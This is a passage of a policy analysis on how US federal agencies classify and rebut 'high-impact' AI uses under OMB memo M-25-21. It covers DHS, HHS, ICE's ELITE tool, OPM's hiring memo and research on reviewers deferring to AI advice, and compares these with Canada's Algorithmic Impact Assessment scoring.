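The share of presumptions rebutted was much higher at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which covers border control, immigration enforcement and airport security. According to *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), from the federal technology news site FedScoop, the department's January inventory had 205 active uses. DHS classed 51 as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It therefore rebutted the presumption for 46 of 97 uses, or 47 per cent.

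Both rates are lower bounds. If agencies marked *u* listed uses simply as "not high-impact", and *d* high-impact uses qualify only under the general definition, the true rate across the government is (110 + *u*)/(555 + *u* − *d*), which rises as either number grows. At DHS, if 10 of the 108 uses marked "not high-impact" were on the list, the rate would be 56 of 107, or 52 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that *u* is above zero. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plans to use generative AI for the first round of scoring essays by health-care scholarship applicants. HHS put this use in one of the risky classes in 2024, but in 2025 it did not even mark it as presumed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The formula also leaves out uses that nobody classified. For example, the Commerce Department published its 2025 inventory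 without the high-impact category.

A high rebuttal rate is not proof of abuse, because the categories are broad and OMB expected some uses to fall outside the definition. An agency that rebutted nothing might have been careless with its paperwork. Determining how many of the 110 rebuttals were right would require looking at how staff use each tool, and the inventories rarely contain enough detail for that.

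### Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services

The two big health agencies were at opposite extremes in the share of uses they classed as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) classed 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, or 59 per cent. HHS, which had the largest inventory in the government, classed 2 of 447, less than half of one per cent. It recognised 15 uses as presumed high-impact and rebutted the presumption for 13 of them.

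Some of the gap between the VA and HHS exists because they do different work. The VA runs hospitals, and its high-impact uses include software that helps review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. Brookings counted 166 uses that support health and medical services at the VA, but only 89 at HHS. This difference still leaves much of the gap unexplained. If only one in ten of those 89 uses were high-impact, HHS would have about nine, without counting its work on benefits or on children in government care.

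HHS had also put four uses in the risky classes in 2024, but classed none of them as high-impact a year later. One helps the Office of Refugee Resettlement check records about children whom border officers have separated from their parents. According to FedScoop, HHS's reason was that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a decision. This is plausible when the tool spots a missing phone number, because staff can then follow it up, but if it wrongly marks a record as complete, staff may not look for the missing parent.

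Another of the four tools had sorted a backlog of reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. Its 2024 description included recommending which reports to read first. A very similar entry in 2025 has a new title and mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS had a good reason to lower the tool's class if it no longer ranks the reports, but if only the description changed, the class depends on who writes the description. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

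### From the 2024 classes to the 2025 class

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories, by agency and name. Of those that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, so about 85 per cent stayed in the riskier class. Eight other uses moved up into it, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis.

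The agencies therefore kept most of their old classifications, as one would expect if officials had reviewed them honestly the first time. Agencies made more than half of the 32 downgrades because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Nine were for AI used in the Justice Department's law enforcement work, including a tool that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

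The matching misses any use whose name changed, such as the HHS tool for child-safety reports. It covers only 183 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and the other 262 are either new or ones Brookings could not match.

### What counts as a principal basis

OMB has never defined "a principal basis". The word "a" implies that a decision can have several principal bases. *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an early 2025 analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that the phrase literally covers any important factor in a decision, even if it is not the main one. Agencies tend to read it more narrowly.

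The dispute predates M-25-21. DHS at first presumed that all its immigration uses of AI were rights-impacting, then withdrew that label from many of them when it applied the principal-basis test. In December 2024 it listed 39 uses as affecting rights or safety and promised to explain how it had reviewed the presumed ones (DHS 2024). Just Security found that the department often relied on human review of the output in making these decisions. For example, border agents use software to tell people from animals and vehicles, and DHS decided that it was not rights-impacting because an agent checks the result before acting. Just Security objects that the tool's whole purpose is to start the chain of events that ends with agents detaining someone.

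On paper, a use can be high-impact under M-25-21 "whether there is or is not human oversight". The most developed official guidance on how human review affects this classification came in August 2026, in a hiring memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's view that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work. OPM adds that the mere presence of a person is not enough, because the review must give the decision a justification of its own.

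This test is sensible for an official who goes back to the data, but it is hard to apply from outside because an official who skims a summary and one who rereads the whole file sign in the same way. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, having a human make the final decision does not take a system off the list.

The critics would set a lower threshold. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it "can be really hard to tell" whether something is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Anex-Ries objects that, under OPM's reading, a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still be exempt from the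 safeguards.

Friedler's question would be easier to answer, but it would also bring in many harmless tools, because almost any search engine or spelling checker in a benefits office is part of some decision. OMB's reasons for M-25-21 include cutting "unnecessary burden", and OPM complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that officials had been "overly cautious" about the standard. M-24-10's phrase "significantly influence" is a middle course, and it would at least have kept the trigger separate from the conclusion. It is less clear that it would have kept more uses in the class, since agencies could also rebut under that memo by disputing whether the AI's output was a principal basis for the decision.

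### ELITE

ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, shows how a rebuttal works. The software company Palantir makes it, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since June 2025. It uses commercial language models to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests), where they are often hard to find. Officers who arrest and deport people use the addresses to decide where to go.

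M-25-21's law enforcement category includes identifying criminal suspects and tracking individuals' locations, which is likely why DHS treated ELITE as presumed high-impact. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, makes three claims to rebut that presumption: that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", that officers review and validate those outputs before they act, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

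The claim about outputs is hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry. In the outputs field, DHS describes "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses", which officers sort by whether they are actionable and share between offices. A lead is more than a piece of data such as an address, because it is a suggestion that officers look for a particular person. DHS could answer that the AI only supplies the address and that ordinary software assembles the lead. M-25-21 supports this argument, because it applies to the functions that depend on AI and not to the whole information system around them. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses ELITE to identify "targets" and direct enforcement, with the help of confidence scores. The inventory entry does not mention scores.

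How much the officers' review protects people depends on what they check. Officers will catch a misread street number if they compare each address with the original warrant, but not if they only consider whether the lead looks promising. The entry doesn't include an error rate or how often officers reject a lead. DHS says nobody used ICE data to develop the models, so the model's maker can't have tested it on these records.

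The claim about the full investigation is much stronger for deciding whom to arrest, since the person's record supplies the grounds, than for deciding where to go. If officers knock on a door because ELITE extracted that address, the address looks like a principal basis for the visit, and a wrong one could bring armed officers to a stranger's home. M-25-21 refers to "decisions or actions", and a visit is an action, so on that view DHS should have kept ELITE in the high-impact class.

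The rebuttal is better than most because it explains what the AI does and why DHS thinks this is harmless. The consequences of being wrong are considerable, though, because a high-impact label would have required ICE to test the address extraction before relying on it and to assess the effect on people who live at the wrong address. Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, criticised the department's inventory more broadly, telling FedScoop that the way it categorised risks, and the lack of identified safeguards, was "jarring to see".

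### The April deadline

The minimum practices were due on 3 April 2026. The VA answered the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Labor reported full compliance. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two general office assistants. Homeland Security and Justice, which have two of the three largest groups of high-impact uses, had not yet published updated inventories.

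Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes the Energy Department as one of the only agencies using one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. The inventories contain 110 determinations, which is roughly what one would expect, since a determination takes much less work than a waiver.

The data on safeguards are poor. According to AI Analytics, about 71 per cent of the 445 high-impact entries are blank for each safeguard. That figure overstates the gap, because OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 are still in development or on trial. Brookings counted only deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85 per cent lack some of the required information. A missing answer does not prove that the agency skipped the work. But even among the 128 entries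 with an answer about appeals, only 16 list an established process, while 78 list one in progress and 34 are marked as not applicable.

Those figures describe the combined 2025 file, and some agencies have since improved their entries. The Brookings study came out less than two weeks after the deadline, so it may well have missed the VA's update.

### Downgrades with and without reasons

DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing safeguard answers but also changed some classifications. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions.

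Customs and Border Protection moved its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted its previously published safeguard answers. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at CDT, called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set", because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence. The agency may have had a good reason, such as a change in what the tool does, but M-25-21 requires it to publish that reason unless a law or government-wide policy prevents it.

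DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. The department describes it as an advanced search function that is not a principal basis for any decision. The tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud. An officer can check a false match, but if the search misses a true match, the application may go through with no sign that anything went wrong. M-25-21's section on understanding risk describes this problem, in which AI "silently declines to take an action". DHS doesn't address the problem in its explanation, but critics at least have a stated reason to dispute.

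By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and published its safeguards, though it marked an appeal process as not applicable. ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It is unclear whether the safeguards influenced that decision. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not helped officers as much as ICE hoped.

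ICE also relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025. Ten months is a long time for a pilot, and M-25-21 exempts pilots only if they are limited in scale and duration. Pilots are still classed as high-impact, so counts of rebuttals don't include this change, even though it removes most of the duties that a rebuttal would.

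### A rebuttal that someone else checked

Outsiders rarely get to examine a determination closely. The exception is a Small Business Administration (SBA) pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. It closely matches one of the 15 listed categories, which includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. SBA managers replied that the use did not qualify, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

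The SBA's inventory did not include the pilot, so it is missing from both the 3,611 uses and the 110 rebuttals. In April the SBA was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. It has since agreed to set up a process for identifying them and to collect its AI uses at least once a year. The inspector general can recommend a classification but not impose one, so the managers' answer stands unless the agency changes it. Even if the tool were classified as high-impact, it could be exempt from the minimum practices while it remains a genuine pilot, provided that the chief AI officer has certified it.

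## Chatbots and hiring tools in US federal agencies

The SBA left its loan-fraud pilot out of its inventory, although the pilot had a single purpose that an official could have recorded. A chatbot is harder to record because employees use it for different purposes. One may use Microsoft's Copilot to shorten a policy report while another uses it to compare job applicants, and each use needs to be classified separately.

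### Twenty uses on one form

Agencies can't list every request that staff type into a chatbot, and OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventories called it "impracticable" to report each instance of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately. Agencies may instead certify 20 common uses together on one form, reporting each use once no matter how many offices rely on it. These uses include scheduling meetings, sorting incoming email, writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings, generating code and unlocking a phone with a face scan.

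For other uses, agencies write separate entries describing the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the supplier and any personal information involved. An agency must also separately report any use it has determined is high-impact, even if that use looks like one of the 20.

The list works much like a presumption that a use is routine, which an agency drops when it finds otherwise. But the 20 entries mostly describe a kind of output, such as a draft or a summary, while the high-impact definition concerns what people do with the output, so a use can easily fit both. The entry on transcription, for example, covers a virtual "meeting or interview", which as worded includes a job interview. Sorting email is harmless in most offices, but it can do harm in an office that receives safety complaints if the AI ranks an urgent one last.

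### How many employees have a chatbot

Generative AI spread quickly through the agencies even before the current inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total AI uses roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110.

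According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the agencies under the CFO Act had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025. The act covers 24 large agencies, so at least 180,000 people had access. Ueland gave no figures on how many of them use the chatbots or for what purposes.

GovExec counted 102 entries in the inventory that run on a version of Copilot and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude, but one entry may represent ten users or ten thousand. Some agencies also published separate lists of their commercial AI products for the first time. Such a list can show that staff have a chatbot, but not whether anyone uses it to make decisions about members of the public.

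Classifying uses has an advantage when an agency changes models. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. An agency that replaces Claude with another model can keep the same entry and class, because the task hasn't changed. But the new model may make different mistakes, so old test results may no longer apply.

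### From a long report to a patient's record

OMB's list of common uses includes summarising the key points of a long report. GovExec reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has an entry called "Summarization of Clinical Data" that it classes as high-impact. The software does much the same thing in both cases, but a doctor may treat a patient based on the clinical summary.

A VA nurse might ask a chatbot to shorten a 200-page audit on Monday, then on Tuesday paste in the notes of a patient who has just arrived from another hospital and ask for a summary to give the doctor. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI is "designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's work, so Tuesday's summary is a new use case even though nobody bought or built anything for it.

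When a nurse uses a chatbot to summarize a patient's record, few people are in a position to notice that the use may be high-impact. The doctor who receives the summary may assume that the nurse wrote it. The chief AI officer relies on offices to report their uses, and the nurse's office doesn't know about this one. The nurse knows what she did but has probably never read the list of presumed high-impact uses. OMB requires an agency to report a use separately only if the agency has determined that it is high-impact. If nobody considers the question, the agency can file an accurate certificate that includes "summarizing" but doesn't mention the patient's record.

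OMB tells agencies to err on the side of inclusion when they are unsure whether to report something. That doesn't help with a nurse who puts clinical notes into a general chatbot without any doubt about whether to report it. The agency could search the chatbot's logs for clinical notes more easily than a company that can't read its customers' text. But OMB's guidance doesn't require this, and it would expose patients' details to more people. The simplest protection may be to give nurses an approved clinical summariser, so that they have little reason to use the general chatbot.

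### Three steps for screening résumés

A personnel officer can put a general-purpose chatbot to a presumed high-impact use by pasting in a résumé, because OMB's list of such uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. OPM thinks agencies lose out by being cautious about using AI in hiring. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. A personnel officer who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other people get the benefit.

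Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), set out how agencies should classify common uses of AI in hiring in a memo issued on 27 August, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. He considers four kinds of use generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring. OPM consulted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but these are not OMB's findings, and each agency must still make and document its own determination.

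A table in the memo applies three steps to each use, shown below for software that screens résumés against a job's minimum qualifications.

1. The agency asks whether the use is presumed high-impact or meets the definition. Résumé screening is presumed high-impact, because it involves pre-employment screening and hiring.
2. The agency asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Kupor's view is that it typically isn't if the AI finds, extracts and summarises the relevant parts of the record, an authorised official reviews the entire package, and the official justifies the decision from the underlying documents. The official must be able to reach the same result from those documents alone.
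3. The agency checks some practical conditions. The AI's output must identify the documents it relies on, the official must have access to them, and the agency must sample the output for accuracy, above all where it would remove someone from consideration.

If the use passes, an official records a determination. Kupor supplies a template for this, with blanks for the tool, the workflow and the reasons. He requires a "documented factual basis" to overcome the presumption, which is more than OMB requires in M-25-21. But he states in a footnote that his memo imposes nothing stricter than M-25-21, so an agency that writes a single sentence could argue that it has done enough.

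Kupor says a signature alone does not count as a review. If officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without going back to the record, the AI is a principal basis for the decision, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies when the recorded reason for a rejection merely restates the AI's. This test is better than asking whether a human was involved, since nearly every hiring process involves a human at some point.

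His conditions also remove much of the reason for buying the software. If 500 people apply for a job, and an official needs ten minutes to read each file but two minutes to read an AI summary, the files take 83 hours and the summaries take 17. The official saves those 66 hours by skipping the independent review that keeps the use out of the high-impact class. AI can still save some time for an official who reads every file, for instance by highlighting the relevant lines, which is OPM's own example. But an agency that reports a large saving has probably stopped meeting the conditions.

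Kupor applies similar reasoning to software that scores and ranks applicants. Such software can stay outside the class if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and checks the result before certifying it.

A use no longer classed as high-impact is exempt from M-25-21's minimum practices, but agencies still have other duties, including honoring veterans' preference, ensuring access for disabled applicants and providing a way to ask for reconsideration. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step, but he called the treatment of applicant evaluation the memo's "most striking example" of an influential tool being left outside the safeguards.

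CBS News reported in September 2026 that the government was about to use AI in interviews with some applicants (*AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*). Kupor's table covers AI that drafts interview questions and AI that scores assessments, but has no separate entry for AI that conducts the interview. If the software chooses the follow-up questions, it shapes the record that the official is supposed to review independently.

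### The résumé tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement

In January 2026, ICE began using an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE classed the tool as high-impact, the opposite of the choice Kupor would later recommend as typical. According to FedScoop, the tool was already in use while the agency was still working on pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and monitoring. OMB did not require those safeguards until April.

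ICE had retired the tool by the July update of the department's inventory. FedScoop reports no explanation from the department, which did not respond to its questions. ICE may have found the safeguards too much work, found the scores useless, or finished its recruitment drive, so the case doesn't prove that the high-impact label stopped a bad tool.

NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening system sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the tool in ICE's inventory. Appeals are not enough to catch this kind of mistake, because someone wrongly excused from training has no reason to complain. The agency has to find it through testing or monitoring, which ICE had not finished setting up for the tool in its inventory.

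If the memo had existed in January, ICE might have kept the tool out of the high-impact class by having officials check how each score followed from the résumé. That would have been difficult with GPT-4, because a language model can list plausible reasons for a score that did not produce it.

### Do reviewers depart from the AI?

Kupor's second step assumes that an official who has seen the AI's output can still reach an independent judgement. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had judged all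 four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

Three places could not be split evenly between the two groups, so each choice showed a preference. Participants first chose without AI, then saw simulated AI recommendations in later rounds. Some recommendations were neutral and others were biased towards one group, with the moderate bias based on the behaviour of real language models. The researchers had 1,526 decisions after excluding failed attention checks and rounds with a display error. These are the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

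| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. With severe bias, they resisted in about one case in ten. Scepticism gave limited protection. Among participants who rated the AI's advice as poor, severe bias against white candidates for well-paid jobs still made them about 45 per cent less likely to prefer those candidates than when they had no advice. Hiring experience made no clear difference, although most participants had little or none.

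An important limit of the experiment as a test of the memo is that the candidates were equally good. Participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they might well have rejected advice to interview someone unqualified. But the experiment also shows a weakness in Kupor's test. A participant could have justified every choice from the résumé, as the memo requires, and the pattern across hundreds of choices would still have come from the AI. A documented reason shows that a decision is defensible, but not that the official would have made it without the advice.

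Evidence from working recruiters is less precise but suggests the same habit. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI, many of them through ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Nearly all felt in control of hiring, but many rarely checked the output. One said she could "almost blindly" advance the applicants an AI agent had approved. Another, who puts AI summaries of interviews in the candidate's file for the hiring manager, said people very seldom go back to the transcripts.

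Surati and colleagues also found that recruiters let AI draft job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, sometimes with little editing. Officials in an agency that did this could read every application in full and still be applying criteria the AI had chosen. Kupor addresses this problem by requiring independent validation of such drafts before use. The interviews can't show how common careless use is, because the researchers invited 560 people, recruited only those who already used AI, and relied on what they remembered.

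Studies outside hiring have had mixed results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which surveys this research, reports that flight crews checked other information less when they had an automated aid, and that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky, however, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. Reviewers can therefore depart from a tool, but a judge who ignores it out of habit isn't necessarily reviewing its recommendations well.

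An agency could measure how much the AI's output affects its own staff's decisions. Suppose that officials agree with the AI on 80 of 100 files when they decide before seeing its output, and that comparable officials who see the output first agree on 95. The AI has probably changed about 15 decisions. Some of these changes may be improvements, because the AI can spot a qualification that a tired reader missed, so someone would need to reread those files. Kupor requires agencies to sample the AI's accuracy, and under his template they are to revisit a determination if audits show that the review isn't working. But he doesn't require them to compare officials' decisions with and without the AI.

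Such a test would matter in a dispute because an outsider has little other evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer. This is hard to prove partly because people disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been, especially when judging whether a hiring decision was fair.

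### What OPM's defenders could reply

Defenders of the memo could accept this evidence, because Kupor doesn't claim that reviewers always think for themselves. He allows the lower class only when officials really review the output, and tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact when officials merely ratify it. The people in the experiment would fail that test. But an agency normally classifies a tool from a description of the planned workflow, before anyone has watched officials use it for six months. If the reviews become careless later, the use should return to the high-impact class, and the agency has to notice the change itself.

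They could also object that the laboratory is a poor model of a federal office. Participants had four minutes, no training and no duty to give reasons, while an official must cite the application and may have to defend the decision later. Preparation may also help. In the Washington experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made somewhat less stereotyped choices, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

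The best evidence for the defenders comes from Denmark. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiters could look at an AI-recommended list of 100 candidates or skip it and search for themselves. They skipped it for 37 per cent of vacancies, so they evidently did not feel bound to follow the software.

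Kaya and Bogers then compared women's chance of being selected with men's, where a ratio of 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters searched alone, and 0.85 when they looked at the AI's list and then did their own search. Recruiters who contacted people from the AI's list also chose a fairer mix than the AI's top picks, so in this study human review corrected part of the software's bias.

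This evidence has limits. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The study measures only gender balance among the people contacted, not whether they were good choices or got the jobs. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Most importantly, these recruiters were looking for people to invite and could add candidates by searching a database of 180,000 CVs. A federal official who screens out applicants has no such second search, so anyone the AI wrongly marks as unqualified is rejected unless the official reopens the file.

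Kaya and Bogers also mention an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which experienced recruiters did worse with high-quality AI than inexperienced ones, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If that holds more widely, human review may weaken as the tools improve. Pressure for speed would weaken it further. The survey of oversight research recommends that people with throughput targets be able to override the machine without harming their careers, and OPM is promoting AI partly to meet its 80-day target.

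The defenders' most practical reply is that human hiring is slow and has its own biases, and that officials who fear the high-impact label may avoid useful software altogether. But Kupor himself reminds agencies that the label "is not a prohibition on adoption". An agency that keeps the label has to test the tool, assess its effects and monitor it. Kupor's conditions still require an agency that drops the label to sample the tool's accuracy, keep its decisions traceable and have officials read the full record. Keeping the label therefore adds fairly little work for an agency that means to meet those conditions, and the public inventory will then include answers about the safeguards.

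## Canada's scored assessment of each government system

Canada's federal departments score their automated systems one at a time, rather than relying on a list of AI uses presumed to be risky. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* before it starts using an automated system for certain decisions. The assessment is a long questionnaire, and the total score from the answers puts the system in one of four levels. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees the government's spending and administration.

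### Which systems need a score

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for a system to fall under the directive. A federal department must use the system, and about 97 institutions count as departments. The department must have developed, bought or significantly changed it after 1 April 2020. The system must contribute to an *administrative decision*, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must assist or replace human judgement. It must also be in use with real clients, which includes pilots whose results affect some clients.

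A system contributes to a decision, and is therefore in scope, if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary about a client, even if the officer makes the final decision. A summariser would therefore need an assessment in Canada even if a US agency could leave it out of the high-impact class because an official reviews the full record.

A chatbot is in scope if officers use it to recommend a course of action or to summarise an applicant's details for an eligibility decision, but not if it directs the public to government websites, summarises a news article or helps staff draft documents. A department that buys an assistant for office drafting therefore doesn't have to score it, and the directive doesn't require departments to publish their reasons for deciding that a system is out of scope.

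### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about *mitigation*, or what the department does to control the risk. Each scored answer is worth a fixed number of points.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Disadvantaged clients, people with disabilities, new legal powers | 10 | 22 |
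| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Explainability, learning while in use, protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, environment, reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security class | 16 | 55 |
| All risk areas | | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | Who the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
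| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation areas | | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to the *raw impact score*. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, currently 62 of 77, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) up to 50, Level III (high) up to 75 and Level IV (very high) up to 100. A system with a raw score of 29 per cent therefore falls in Level I if the department earns the deduction.

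A system can't reach the upper half of the scale through harm to people alone. If it got every point for its impact and its kind of decision, and none elsewhere, it would score 60 of 169, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. The data section counts for slightly more than the impact section, and data problems can hurt people too. But adding everything into one score can hide one very serious answer among many mild ones.

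A department's duties increase with the system's level. Under the directive's 2023 text, the department must publish a general explanation of how a Level I system reaches common results. At Level II it must also get a review from at least one qualified expert, who may work for the government. It must analyse the effects on gender and other identity factors, tell clients about the automation, and explain each refusal to the person concerned. At Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system, which also needs at least two expert reviewers. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but the kind of expert review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the level. At every level, departments must take legal advice, test and monitor the system,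 and offer ways to challenge decisions.

### A hiring tool's score from start to finish

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has scored a hiring tool for its own use. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, released in February 2024, describe a pilot of Knockri, commercial software that conducts and marks recorded interviews. The software transcribes each answer, picks out work-related behaviours, and calculates the share of behaviours on a prepared list that the candidate mentioned. The Secretariat planned to use it on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

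The questionnaire then in use had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, as an older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat shows. The published answers add up as follows:

1. The project section adds nothing, because the Secretariat answered "no" on public scrutiny, vulnerable clients and very high stakes.
2. The algorithm adds 3 points because it is a trade secret.
3. The decision adds 1 point because it concerns employment.
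4. The impact section adds 13 points, including 4 because the people who use the system did not develop it.
5. The data section adds 16 points, mostly because an outside company collected the data and the tool connects to other IT systems.
6. The raw score is 33 out of 126, or 26.2 per cent, which is Level II.
7. The mitigation score is 37 out of 46, or 80.4 per cent, just enough for the deduction.
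8. The final score is 33 × 0.85, or about 28 points. That is 22.2 per cent, so the tool is in Level I.

The tool would have stayed in Level II with one fewer mitigation point, and at least two of the 37 points are doubtful. The Secretariat gave itself a point for having undertaken a privacy assessment, but it expected to finish that assessment in April 2024, two months after it published the score. It gave itself another for removing identifying details from personal information, but the method it described was to keep the information for five years and then delete it.

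The Secretariat also answered that the tool does not use personal information as input, although its input is recordings of candidates' answers. On the same version of the questionnaire, other departments received 4 points for a "yes" to that question and 2 more if the information fed into decisions about the same people. Those 6 points would have raised the raw score to 39, which would have put the tool in Level II even after the deduction.

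Some of the written reasons are also weak. The Secretariat rated the effect on individuals' economic interests as "little to no impact", partly because the number of job openings stays the same however it selects people. That is true of the labour market as a whole, but an individual candidate can still lose a job because the software misunderstood an answer.

Because the tool was in Level I, the Secretariat did not have to get an expert review or notify candidates. It still planned to email candidates about the software, let them choose an in-person interview, have staff review every candidate, and compare the software's marks with human ones. The lower level therefore probably mattered most because it removed the requirement for an expert review, which might have caught the mistakes in the form. EU and US officials start from the assumption that software for screening job applicants is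 risky, whereas in Canada the connection to hiring added one point out of 33.

### Two scores for much the same tool

The same analyst assessed two versions of a tool for sorting old employment insurance claims, so comparing the assessments is a useful check on consistency. The tool predicts whether recalculating a claim would raise the payment, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the department can then close the claims with no predicted change.

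The first tool scored 27 points and was in Level II, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The second scored 30 points but was in Level I, because the Secretariat had changed the questionnaire in between and 30 points was now a smaller share of the maximum. The analyst also answered "yes" in the first assessment, but not the second, when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. Answering "yes" again would have added 3 points and put the second tool in Level II.

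In the later assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada also answered that the tool connects to other IT systems and that it uses its information in a closed system with no connections to any other. These answers contradict each other, at least on their plain meaning.

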